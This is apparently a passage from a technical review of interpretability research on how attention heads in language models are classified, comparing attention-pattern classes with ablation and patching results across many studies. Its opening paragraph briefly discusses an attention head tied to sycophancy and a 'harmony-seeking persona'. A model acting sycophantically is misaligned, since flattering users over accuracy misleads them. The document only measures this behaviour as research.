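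The paper also presents an opposite case, though with weaker evidence. None of its six descriptive measures flagged head 7 in layer 30, but the head stood out under ablation because setting its output to zero did 13 to 23 times as much damage as replacing it with an average. The paper takes this to mean that the head carries information specific to sycophancy. But if using an average does so much less damage, most of the head's effect probably comes from a constant output. Better evidence that the head is specific to sycophancy is that zeroing it disrupted the harmony-seeking persona 2.34 times as much as the other two.

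### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared a class of heads defined by attention pattern with one defined by causal role in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head twice. They measured the induction score on lists of 50 random tokens repeated once, and used Todd and colleagues' average indirect effect as the function-vector score. In each model, the top 2 percent of heads on the first score counted as induction heads, and the top 2 percent on the second counted as function-vector heads.

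In seven models the two lists had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2 percent is about 20 heads, so a 5 to 15 percent overlap is one to three heads. Two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one on average. The smallest model has only 48 heads, so each list contains a single head, and a lack of overlap there is only weak evidence of a difference.

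The two scores were nevertheless correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Among 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place. A head with an induction pattern is therefore more likely to have a function-vector role, but labeling every induction head as a function-vector head would be wrong at least 85 percent of the time.

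A high percentile also doesn't mean a head attends much like an induction head. Most heads score low on both measures, so a head can outrank 90 percent of the others with a modest score.

#### Removing one kind and keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt next removed increasing shares of the heads, from 1 percent to 20 percent, by replacing their outputs with averages. They measured few-shot accuracy, or how often a model answers correctly after seeing ten examples of a task. They had used 26 tasks to score the heads and tested the removals on 19 others.

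At first, both kinds of head seemed to matter. Removing function-vector heads did the most harm, but removing induction heads also did more harm than removing random ones. The two effects became more similar as the researchers removed more heads, possibly because longer lists have more heads in common. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment, removing the heads with the highest induction scores except any in the top 2 percent for function vectors, and the heads with the highest function-vector scores except any in the top 2 percent for induction.

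With this change, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it seriously. Most of the harm from removing induction heads in the first experiment had therefore come from heads that scored highly on both measures. Removing the two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model.

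Some of the damage from removing function-vector heads is expected, because the researchers selected these heads for helping with few-shot tasks. Testing on different tasks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the new tasks are of the same general type. The result for induction heads is more informative, because heads that share the induction pattern differ in how much they contribute to few-shot tasks, and the pattern alone doesn't show which ones contribute.

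Function-vector heads also differ in their effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive each head was to the labels in the examples. Some of these heads supported the right answer, while others, which the paper calls "cancellers", worked against it.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes another mismatch. In the paper, a model learns from its prompt to add one to every sum, as in "1 + 1 = 3". The circuit responsible resembles an induction circuit, but each of its heads writes a different part of the "+1" operation, where an ordinary induction head would copy a token. None of these heads was among the function-vector heads, even though they also carry information about the task.

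#### The opposite result on longer texts

Olsson and colleagues had concluded that induction heads drive in-context learning, but they used a different measure. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. A model that uses context well should do better on the later token. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference and measured it on 10,000 texts.

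This measure gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads.

The induction heads that seemed dispensable in the few-shot tests were therefore useful for predicting long texts. This may be because long texts repeat names and phrases, which a copying head can help predict, while the few-shot tasks ask for answers that the prompt doesn't contain. Researchers have called both measures "in-context learning", so two researchers could test the same heads for what sounds like the same ability and reach opposite conclusions.

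#### Heads that changed during training

The correlation between induction scores and function-vector scores may come partly from how heads change during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight training checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had earlier scored as high on induction as the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose.

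Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Alternatively, these heads may implement both mechanisms, and their induction scores may fall because they now divide their attention between the two.

Yin and Steinhardt favor the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of harm. This isn't decisive, because doing two jobs may lower a head's induction score enough to place it in that group. A better test, which they suggest as future work, would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

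A fall in induction score is not specific to heads that become function-vector heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) checked every head separately at each stage of training in three models with about a billion parameters. Induction appeared early in all three, but the heads responsible kept changing, and even some of the strongest lost the pattern.

### "Novelty" heads in 17 models

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested a class of heads defined by attention alone. They began with recordings of people's brain activity and eye movements. The participants saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, here B. Language models did the same task with words or symbols after three solved examples.

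The researchers first looked for heads in Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs resembled the brain recordings. The task used eight patterns, which make 28 pairs. A head scored highly if its outputs differed most for the pairs that produced the most different brain responses.

They then clustered the 20 highest-scoring heads by how they distributed attention over the seven symbols. Nine heads favored a symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, and the researchers called these novelty heads. Seven favored repeated symbols, and they called these repetition heads. The other four formed a mixed group.

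The researchers used the average profile of each of the two larger groups as a template. They compared every head in 17 models (3 to 72 billion parameters) with both templates, counting a correlation of at least 0.5 as a match. They also clustered the 20 most brain-like heads in each model without using the templates. A novelty-like profile appeared in all 17 models and a repetition-like one in 13, so these ways of attending aren't peculiar to one model.

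To test whether the heads matter, the researchers set more and more of them to zero, starting with the best matches, and compared the accuracy with the accuracy after removing the same number of random heads. They did the same for heads ranked by other scores. The table gives the largest average drop in accuracy beyond the drop from random removal.

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
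|---|---|---|
| Highest function-vector score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Most consistent output across formats | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most similar to the brain recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Closest to the repetition template | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Closest to the novelty template | no more than 0.3 points | – |

At most removal levels, removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads. When 30 percent of the heads were removed, the models were about 14 points more accurate if the removed heads were the ones closest to the novelty template than if they were chosen at random. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads closest to the template, out of 5,120, lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 percent, while removing 800 at random typically lowered it to below 50 percent.

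The function-vector heads provide the most direct comparison. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears only once is also the correct answer, and there these heads tended to attend to it too. The two groups of heads thus attended to the same symbol, but removing one ruined performance while removing the other hardly affected it.

#### How much the novelty result shows

On average, 46.7 percent of all heads matched the novelty template. When a template fits nearly half of a model's heads, those heads are unlikely to all do the same job. The high match rate also explains why nine of the 20 brain-like heads fit the template, since a random draw would give about that many. The random heads used for comparison must also have included many novelty heads.

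The template may fit so many heads because of how the researchers calculated the profiles. They divided each head's attention to each of the seven symbols by its total attention to all seven. A head that spends 99 percent of its attention on the first token of the prompt and 1 percent on the symbols can therefore get the same profile as a head that attends only to the symbols. Some of the novelty heads may have barely attended to the sequence. If so, the small effect of removing them would be weak evidence about heads that attend strongly to the odd symbol.

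The position of the heads in the model also matters. The random heads weren't matched by layer, and a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-70B gave a very different result. The researchers removed 130 repetition heads, mostly from the middle layers, and then 130 novelty heads from the same or nearby layers. Removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the novelty heads lowered it by 15 points, more than removing the 800 closest matches had in the main experiment.

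We can't tell whether 15 points is unusually high, because the researchers didn't remove 130 other heads from the same layers. But the result rules out the claim that novelty heads do nothing. The order of removal in the main experiment may have favored layers where most heads matter less, whatever their attention pattern.

Zero ablation can make heads that write large constant vectors look important, which may partly explain why ablating random heads did more damage than ablating novelty heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) also warns that accuracy can't show further damage once it has reached its floor, and that researchers need separate controls to tell a specific effect from general disruption.

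*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a similar case in biology, using a model trained on the gene activity of individual cells. It ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known cases of one gene regulating another. Replacing the attention of the five best-matching heads with equal weights left the model's score at 0.704, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The heads whose attention made biological sense mattered no more than others. This evidence is weak too, because the drop from random removal was so small that the test could hardly have shown a large difference.

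### Tasks that nobody has tested

A head that seems idle may matter for a task that the researchers didn't test. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small looks harmful if researchers only test it on completing sentences about Mary and John, because it lowers the score of the right name. On web text, the head improves the model's predictions overall by making the model less overconfident. The induction heads in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments looked unimportant until the researchers changed the measure.

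Pinier and colleagues tested this possibility by removing novelty heads from Llama-3.1-70B on eight tasks, including ordinary prose, verse with repeated passages, finding a fact in a long text, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Removing these heads did less damage than a typical random removal on seven of the tasks and about the same on prose. On every task, removing certain other heads did serious harm, so the tests could detect important heads. These results make a hidden role less likely, though the researchers don't rule one out.

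Similar heads in Pythia-1.4B showed a clearer novelty pattern as training progressed, but they did not become important to the tasks tested. Removing the 32 closest matches from the finished model lowered accuracy on the pattern task only from 42.5 to 39.5 percent.

Pinier and colleagues suggest that the novelty pattern could be a "spandrel", a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin brought into biology for a by-product that natural selection didn't directly favor. Softmax makes every head distribute its attention over the available tokens, so a head can have a recognizable pattern even when its output has little influence on the answer. This doesn't explain why so many heads attend more to the odd symbol, which Pinier and colleagues leave open.

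## Do causal tests give one stable grouping?

Causal tests don't give one stable grouping of heads. Two careful tests of the same model can select different components or give the same head opposite roles. Some of these disagreements are harmless because the components are interchangeable, but others change what we should conclude about a head.

### Different circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether the circuit for a copying task depends on how common the tokens in the text are. Each prompt has five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the same five tokens again, after which the model should produce the target. The rule is the same for rare and common tokens, so there is no obvious reason for the model to use two mechanisms.

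The researchers sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in Pythia's training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew three sets of prompts per condition and extracted a circuit from each set, for a total of 75 circuits. They used ACDC, an automated method that goes through the connections between components and drops those whose corruption barely changes the output. Each circuit is therefore a list of connections between heads and MLPs.

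In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37 percent of their combined connections, and circuits for rare tokens were larger. Two circuits from the same band shared only 39 percent, so most of the difference came from the extraction method. Comparing only the parts of circuits from different bands might have suggested that the model handles rare and common words separately.

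The circuits also worked on text from other bands, where they were on average only 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate than on their own. The largest model was a partial exception. Its circuits for common tokens reached only 72 percent accuracy on rare tokens, compared with 92 percent for its rare-token circuits on common tokens. The researchers attribute this to the difference in size.

The connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core, which recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance in the four models above 70 million parameters. A stricter core, limited to connections found in all five, recovered 71 percent in the smallest model and only 14 percent in the largest.

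In another test, the researchers added each band's "specific" connections to the strict core. Other bands gained 81 to 97 percent as much accuracy as the band the connections came from. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the added connections may have included some that several bands shared. The gains were as large as the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuits, yet the paper also reports that connections unique to one band add almost nothing.

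The best evidence for a single mechanism comes from a test that doesn't depend on the circuits. The researchers took the intact model's internal state on a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 percent of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

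To check whether these methods can detect separate mechanisms, the researchers built a case where they knew there were two. They trained ten small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and use a memorized table after another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads harmed only the copying, and removing MLPs harmed only the memorized answers. Circuits for the two rules shared 21 percent of their connections, compared with 79 percent for two circuits for the same rule, and adding one rule's connections didn't help with the other. The methods can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be harder to tell apart.

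A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with 94 to 99 percent of the gain carrying over between bands.

#### Two ways to score the same circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by corrupting everything outside it, but they can define "outside" in two ways. The first keeps only the selected connections. The second keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. In the largest Pythia model, the strict core scored about 12 percent under the first definition and about 97 percent under the second, a gap of 85 points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model.

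Classifying heads by ablating or keeping each one whole treats all of a head's outgoing connections alike. Such a test can show that a head belongs to a circuit without showing which later components use its output.

The heads were more stable than their connections. The strict core included 48 to 91 percent of the components in the circuits, depending on the model. In the largest model, it included all 25 heads with the usual induction pattern. So when two lists of connections have little overlap, the heads in them may still overlap more.

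#### Searching for a second circuit

Overlap can also be low because the search was designed to reduce it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes the Mary-and-John sentences, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of all the connections in either circuit.

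They argue that this differs from backup heads, which take over after other heads are removed, because the alternatives coexist in normal operation. Their evidence for coexistence is weaker than their evidence that both circuits can do the task. They tested each circuit with every other connection set to zero, which never happens in normal operation. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy was 46 percent, although the model still had 93 percent of the second circuit's connections. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when much of the model is switched off.

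### Heads that work against the answer

Heads with opposite effects are a bigger problem for a taxonomy than interchangeable circuits. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labeled A or B, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. In one family of tasks, the rule compares the numbers with each other or with a threshold, such as "A if they add up to more than 7". In the other, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

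The paper sorted the heads that respond to the example labels by comparing prompts that ended in the same pair but followed different rules, and measuring how far each head's direct contribution moved the model toward the right label. It called heads that accounted for at least 5 percent of the change "writers", and heads that pushed at least 5 percent the other way "cancellers". Across two rule families and three models, this gave 54 writers and 27 cancellers, with some heads counted twice, once in each family.

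Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero improved accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six cases. Before this change, the models chose the right one of two labels only 55 to 61 percent of the time.

Opposite effects can cancel out when researchers test heads together. The paper measured a model's preference for the right label as that label's log-probability minus the wrong label's. In the smallest model, on the threshold tasks, removing the eight writers lowered this preference by 0.25, and removing the six cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing all 14 changed it by less than 0.01, so a researcher who tested them only as a group would have concluded that they were irrelevant.

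Another problem is that a list of the "most important" heads can mix those that help with those that hinder if it ranks them by the size of their effect and ignores the sign. An effect of −0.3 would then rank above one of +0.2. The paper made such a list of 20 heads for each model and rule family, and the table combines the three models.

| Rule family | Writers on the lists | Cancellers on the lists |
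|---|---|---|
| Threshold and comparison | 1 of 27 | 9 of 14 |
| Divisibility | 16 of 27 | 1 of 13 |

Heads with neither label filled most places on the lists. But among the labeled heads, the same ranking rule selected mainly cancellers for one family and mainly writers for the other.

This doesn't show that the function-vector heads of Todd and colleagues are a mixed class. They rank heads by signed average indirect effect, so a head that lowers the right answer's probability should rank near the bottom. The paper didn't compare its heads with a list selected by Todd and colleagues' method.

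### Heads that represent a concept

*Causality ≠ Invariance* ranked heads both by their effect on the answer and by the consistency of their outputs. Its prompts covered seven relations, such as antonyms and past tenses, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. To measure consistency, the researchers compared each head's outputs on every pair of 1,050 prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were more alike for prompts about the same relation than for prompts about different relations, whatever their format. The highest scorers were concept-vector heads.

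The table shows how many of them also ranked among the function-vector heads, the ones with the largest effects.

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The longer lists, of 100 heads each, have 28 heads in common. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 100 would share only about ten. The two scores therefore seem to measure different but related properties.

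Adding the outputs of concept-vector heads can change a model's answer, which complicates the view that function-vector heads cause the answer while concept-vector heads only represent the concept. In a steering experiment, researchers gave models prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation, then added the summed outputs of either concept-vector heads or function-vector heads. For the word "salty", concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when taken from English prompts, 54 from French prompts and 35 from multiple-choice prompts. The function vector from English prompts raised it by 56 points, but the one from French prompts mostly promoted French antonyms.

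Concept-vector heads can thus change the model's answer, even though activation patching didn't select them. This is probably because patching starts from a prompt with scrambled examples, so it finds heads that can restore a missing task. Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the task, and they seem only to strengthen a task that is already present. So whether a head counts as "causal" depends partly on whether the test measures its ability to start a task or to strengthen one.

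The paper offers two explanations. Concept-vector heads may recognize the task and function-vector heads carry it out, or the concept-vector heads may be a backup. Pinier and colleagues' removals, described earlier, give some reason to think that heads with consistent outputs matter in normal use. But they removed almost a fifth of all heads before the damage peaked, and those heads probably included many function-vector heads.

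### Two selection rules in Mamba-2

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar mismatch in Mamba-2, a non-transformer model. Mamba models carry a compressed summary of the text forward from token to token, and a gate controls how strongly each token changes the summary. A "head" in Mamba-2 is a group of channels that share a gate, so it has no attention pattern. The gates respond unusually strongly to the marker at the start of a text and to line breaks, much as attention heads often attend to the first token.

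Jiang and Zhang selected one set of heads whose gates responded specifically to the start marker and a second set of heads with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads, and only 13 heads were in both.

They suppressed each set's output and compared the resulting increase in the model's prediction loss with the increase from suppressing the same number of random heads. An increase of 1 means the probability of the correct token typically fell to about 37 percent of its former value. They also tested the heads in only one set, to check whether the shared heads accounted for the whole effect.

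| Model and tokens predicted | All of A | All of B | Only in A | Only in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

Both full sets did more damage than random heads in every row, so neither selection rule found all the heads that matter. But the last row is the only one where the unshared heads of both sets also did more damage than random heads. At the start of a text in the larger model, B's effect came almost entirely from the 13 shared heads. So the two sets are less independent than their small overlap suggests.

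The gates also accounted for little of the effect of the important heads they were used to identify. Altering the gates of the heads in A changed the loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3.

The study also shows that a high similarity score can be misleading. Jiang and Zhang identified a third group, heads that respond to both the start marker and line breaks, and compared the group's responses to the two. The cosine similarity was 0.89 to 0.90, where 1 means the responses are proportional, but random heads matched for number and layer scored 0.82 to 0.86. Suppressing this third group also didn't have the same effects as suppressing A.

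The researchers found no such ambiguity in the older Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate, or in four Pythia transformers. They suspect that sharing a gate forces each Mamba-2 head to serve several functions, so attention heads may not behave like Mamba-2 heads.

### What a causal class depends on

A head's causal class depends first on the task. In the smallest Pythia model, the heads that acted as cancellers on the threshold tasks also worked against the right answer when the model had to name a country's capital. But they helped on antonyms, where removing them lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56.

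Causal results also depend on the input within one task, as the frequency bands showed. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can substantially change the discovered circuit. A head's effect may also differ on text unlike any the researchers tested.

The type of ablation can reverse the result. On the divisibility tasks, setting the writers' outputs to zero in the billion-parameter model lowered accuracy from 54.6 to 31.2 percent, but replacing them with their averages (mean ablation) raised it to 63.4 percent. Mean ablation of the writers improved accuracy on these tasks in all three models, and by more than mean ablation of the cancellers did. By that test, the labels "writer" and "canceller" look almost backward. *Thinking Sparks!* found a milder problem. The practical versions of mean ablation it tried often barely distinguished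 one group of heads from another.

In the same experiment, the result depended on the measure. When mean ablation of the writers improved accuracy, it still lowered the average preference for the right label. This can happen because a few large losses can outweigh many small gains in an average, while accuracy counts only whether each answer is right. Accuracy can mislead too. Most sums aren't divisible by the chosen number, so unless the prompts were balanced, a change that merely pushed the model toward the more common label would improve accuracy without making the model better at applying the rule.

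The effect of removing a component also depends on which other components remain, as the backup heads and causal head gating showed. In the larger Mamba-2 model, removing set A and the third group together increased the loss on line breaks by 9.36, while the increases from removing each separately added up to 6.63.

"Writer" is therefore short for something like "a head that raises the average preference for the right label on these prompts when the rest of the model is intact".

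### Does it help to state the conditions?

One reply is that researchers should keep causal classes and report their tests better. The boiling point of water changes with pressure, but chemists can still classify liquids by boiling point if they state the pressure. Researchers could likewise state the task, text, ablation and measure, then repeat the test.

The reply works well when the conditions are fixed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task, using two separate halves of the prompts. The head rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974. The top five heads from the first half had an average effect of 0.412 on the second, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. Writers and cancellers also kept their opposing group effects when the paper moved them from one rule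 family to the other.

Repeating a test under stated conditions can also catch mistakes. The GPT-2 study found that one program set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had mixed its heads together. The program's five most important heads had none in common with the five from the corrected version. But the study couldn't establish that the corrected version's five heads were specific to copying. The evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, relative to random heads, was suggestive at first (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274).

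In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much agreement researchers gain by holding their choices fixed. He extracted circuits for the Mary-and-John task from GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The combinations varied in search method, ablation, corrupted text, measure, size threshold, prompts and random sample. About half produced a usable circuit, and he turned each one into a standard statement of which layers performed the task and how many components took part.

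Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement located the work in early layers, and the next most common located it in late layers. Fixing the measure reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but the statements still differed 59.4 percent of the time. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only the layers given in the statements, they differed 27.1 percent of the time.

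He also found that the circuits weren't interchangeable. Whether one circuit got a sentence right barely predicted whether another would (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement). Agreement was much higher in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, where pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78 to 93 percent of prompts. But those circuits were right about 90 percent of the time, and two circuits that accurate would agree about that often even if their errors were unrelated. Neither study shows that different circuits make the same mistakes. The swaps of internal states in the intact model are better evidence that the copying task uses one mechanism.

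Mahale's figures probably exaggerate the problem for someone who checks that a circuit works. A third of his usable circuits had only ten connections, while more than a quarter had 10,000, so a circuit of one size could overlap with one of the other by at most 0.1 percent. Accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 percent depending on circuit size, and 51 percent is close to guessing between two names. Requiring circuits to perform well would remove many of the disagreements, though the study doesn't show how many.

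Researchers have proposed further checks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running the extraction at least three times and keeping only the connections that appear in most of the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests that weighting connections by importance might reveal a stable core inside a changing periphery. Jiang and Zhang propose selecting heads by a second rule and ablating those selected under only one of the two rules, which took only two extra runs in their study.

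These checks can make a claim about one head on one task reliable, but they are less useful for building a general taxonomy. Nobody has a rule that predicts how a head's role changes with the task or the type of ablation, so researchers have to retest each label when those conditions change.

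## Can attention patterns predict what causal tests miss?

Attention patterns can sometimes predict how a model will handle unfamiliar text, even when the heads that show those patterns fail causal tests. The best evidence comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the attention patterns of heads in several hundred small transformers with the models' later behavior.

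Ablation and patching measure what happens when a researcher changes something inside a model. Li and colleagues wanted to predict what happens when only the text changes. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but moving the needle won't prevent it. Similarly, a class of heads that fails an ablation test might still help predict what happens when the text changes.

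### One training set, two rules

The models read a string of parentheses and answer "true" or "false". Two rules fit their training data. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires every closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one, as in arithmetic. The training data excluded every string on which the rules disagree, and the researchers tested the models on 1,000 such strings.

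| String | Used for | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | training | true | true |
| `())(((` | training | false | false |
| `())())` | training | false | false |
| `())(()` | test | true | false |

A model that follows the counting rule accepts every test string, and one that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

Li and colleagues trained 270 models, varying the number of layers (one to three), the number of heads per layer (two or four), and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. For each combination, they trained 15 models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. All 270 were at least 99 percent accurate on new strings of the kind used in training, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them. On the test strings, 66 models accepted everything and three rejected everything. Many fell in between,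 including 18 one-layer models that accepted any test string starting with an opening parenthesis.

### Heads that track nesting

The researchers defined the depth at position $j$ as the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones:

$$d(j) = o(j) - c(j)$$

Depth never falls below zero in a properly nested string, so a symbol with negative depth is a violation. The models answer at a marker after the string, and the researchers examined how much attention each head gave to each symbol from that marker. A head tracks nesting on a string if it gives every violation more attention than every non-violating symbol, or if it gives every violation less.

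Nearly all the heads that did this reliably were of two kinds. A violation-detecting head favors the violations. A sign-matching head favors violations if the string ends at a negative depth and the other symbols otherwise. A head had to fit the description on at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both violations and other symbols.

| String | Depths | Violation-detecting head favors | Sign-matching head favors |
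|---|---|---|---|
| `())(((` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | symbol 3 | all but symbol 3 |
| `())())` | 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2 | symbols 3, 5 and 6 | symbols 3, 5 and 6 |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | symbol 3 | all but symbol 3 |

Among models with heads that tracked nesting on training-like strings, 81 percent had only the sign-matching kind. None of these heads were in a model's first layer, and no one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

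### How well the heads predicted the rule

Li and colleagues counted a model as following the nesting rule if it rejected more than half of the test strings. Of the two- and three-layer models with a head that tracked nesting on training-like strings, 96 percent followed the rule. But about a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so the presence of one is much more informative than its absence.

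They then tried to predict the rule for held-out models. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen non-nesting model, where 0.5 is chance. For the first column, they fitted the predictors on other models that mostly shared the held-out models' settings. For the second, they excluded any model with the same depth and weight decay as the held-out models.

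| Predictor | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already tested similar models could therefore look up the training settings instead of examining the heads. The heads were useful when the settings were new. The first column also includes one-layer models, which are easy cases because they never have these heads and never learn nesting.

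The second row weakens the case for the class of heads, because the five statistics predicted the rule slightly better than the heads did. These statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, and none of them refers to depth or violations. The experiment is good evidence that attention patterns carry information about the rule, but it doesn't show that sorting heads into these classes is the best way to extract it. The advantage of the classes is that a person can understand why they might be related to nesting.

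### What ablation showed

To test whether the models relied on these patterns, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. They did this to all heads at once so that every model got the same treatment. A transformer can in principle check nesting with uniform attention, so the ablation didn't make the rule impossible to follow.

Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting the test strings, as expected if those heads helped apply the rule, while models with sign-matching heads became better. Altering one head at a time or replacing each head's pattern with its average had smaller effects in the same directions. Both kinds of head indicated the nesting rule, but sign-matching attention interfered with applying it.

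Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either spandrels, as Pinier and colleagues suggested for novelty heads, or useful heads that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are leftovers from early training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers but made these heads more common.

But the reversal depends on how the heads are labeled. It appeared when the researchers labeled heads by what they attended to on the test strings. When they labeled heads using training-like strings instead, ablation tended to make models with either kind of head worse at rejecting the test strings. One likely reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on training-like strings became violation-detecting on the test strings. Anyone predicting behavior in advance has to use the labels from training-like strings, and with those labels the conflict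 between prediction and causal role mostly disappears.

The same ablation lowered accuracy on training-like strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and a model's change on these strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its change on the test strings. Li and colleagues conclude that an ablation with little effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism, because backup components may compensate for a missing head on familiar text but not on unfamiliar text. The low correlation probably exaggerates the mismatch, since the changes on training-like strings varied so little. Even so, a researcher who ablated heads only on training-like strings would have thought that attention patterns hardly mattered.

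### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study on 79 larger, six-layer transformers that turn English statements into questions and differ only in their random seeds. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could do so by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

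In 59 of the 79 models, at least one head in the first three layers consistently put more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in training-like sentences. The reported accuracy figures imply that about 45 of these 59 models followed the main-clause rule, compared with about 8 of the other 20. Having such a head therefore predicted that a model would follow the rule, but ablating the heads changed the models' use of it by less than one percentage point on average.

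In the training-like sentences, the main auxiliary is always also the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it fits either rule. A researcher with only one of these models could not have worked out which rule it followed from the head's pattern. The researchers could connect the pattern to the rule because they could check how dozens of similar models behaved.

### Is prediction enough?

Li and colleagues defend their approach with instrumentalism, the view in philosophy of science that a theory is a tool for predicting observations and needn't describe the hidden causes correctly. By this standard, "sign-matching head" is a good category if it helps us predict what models do, regardless of ablation results. Pheneticists likewise valued a classification for the predictions it allowed. Li and colleagues also distinguish the ability to control a model from the ability to simulate it, and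 count either as understanding. An earlier workshop paper on the same parentheses task, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), challenged the idea that only causal interventions can explain a model's behavior.

The argument is persuasive when the goal is to choose between models. If 15 models all score 99 percent and someone must pick one to handle unfamiliar strings, they need to know which models will fail but not why.

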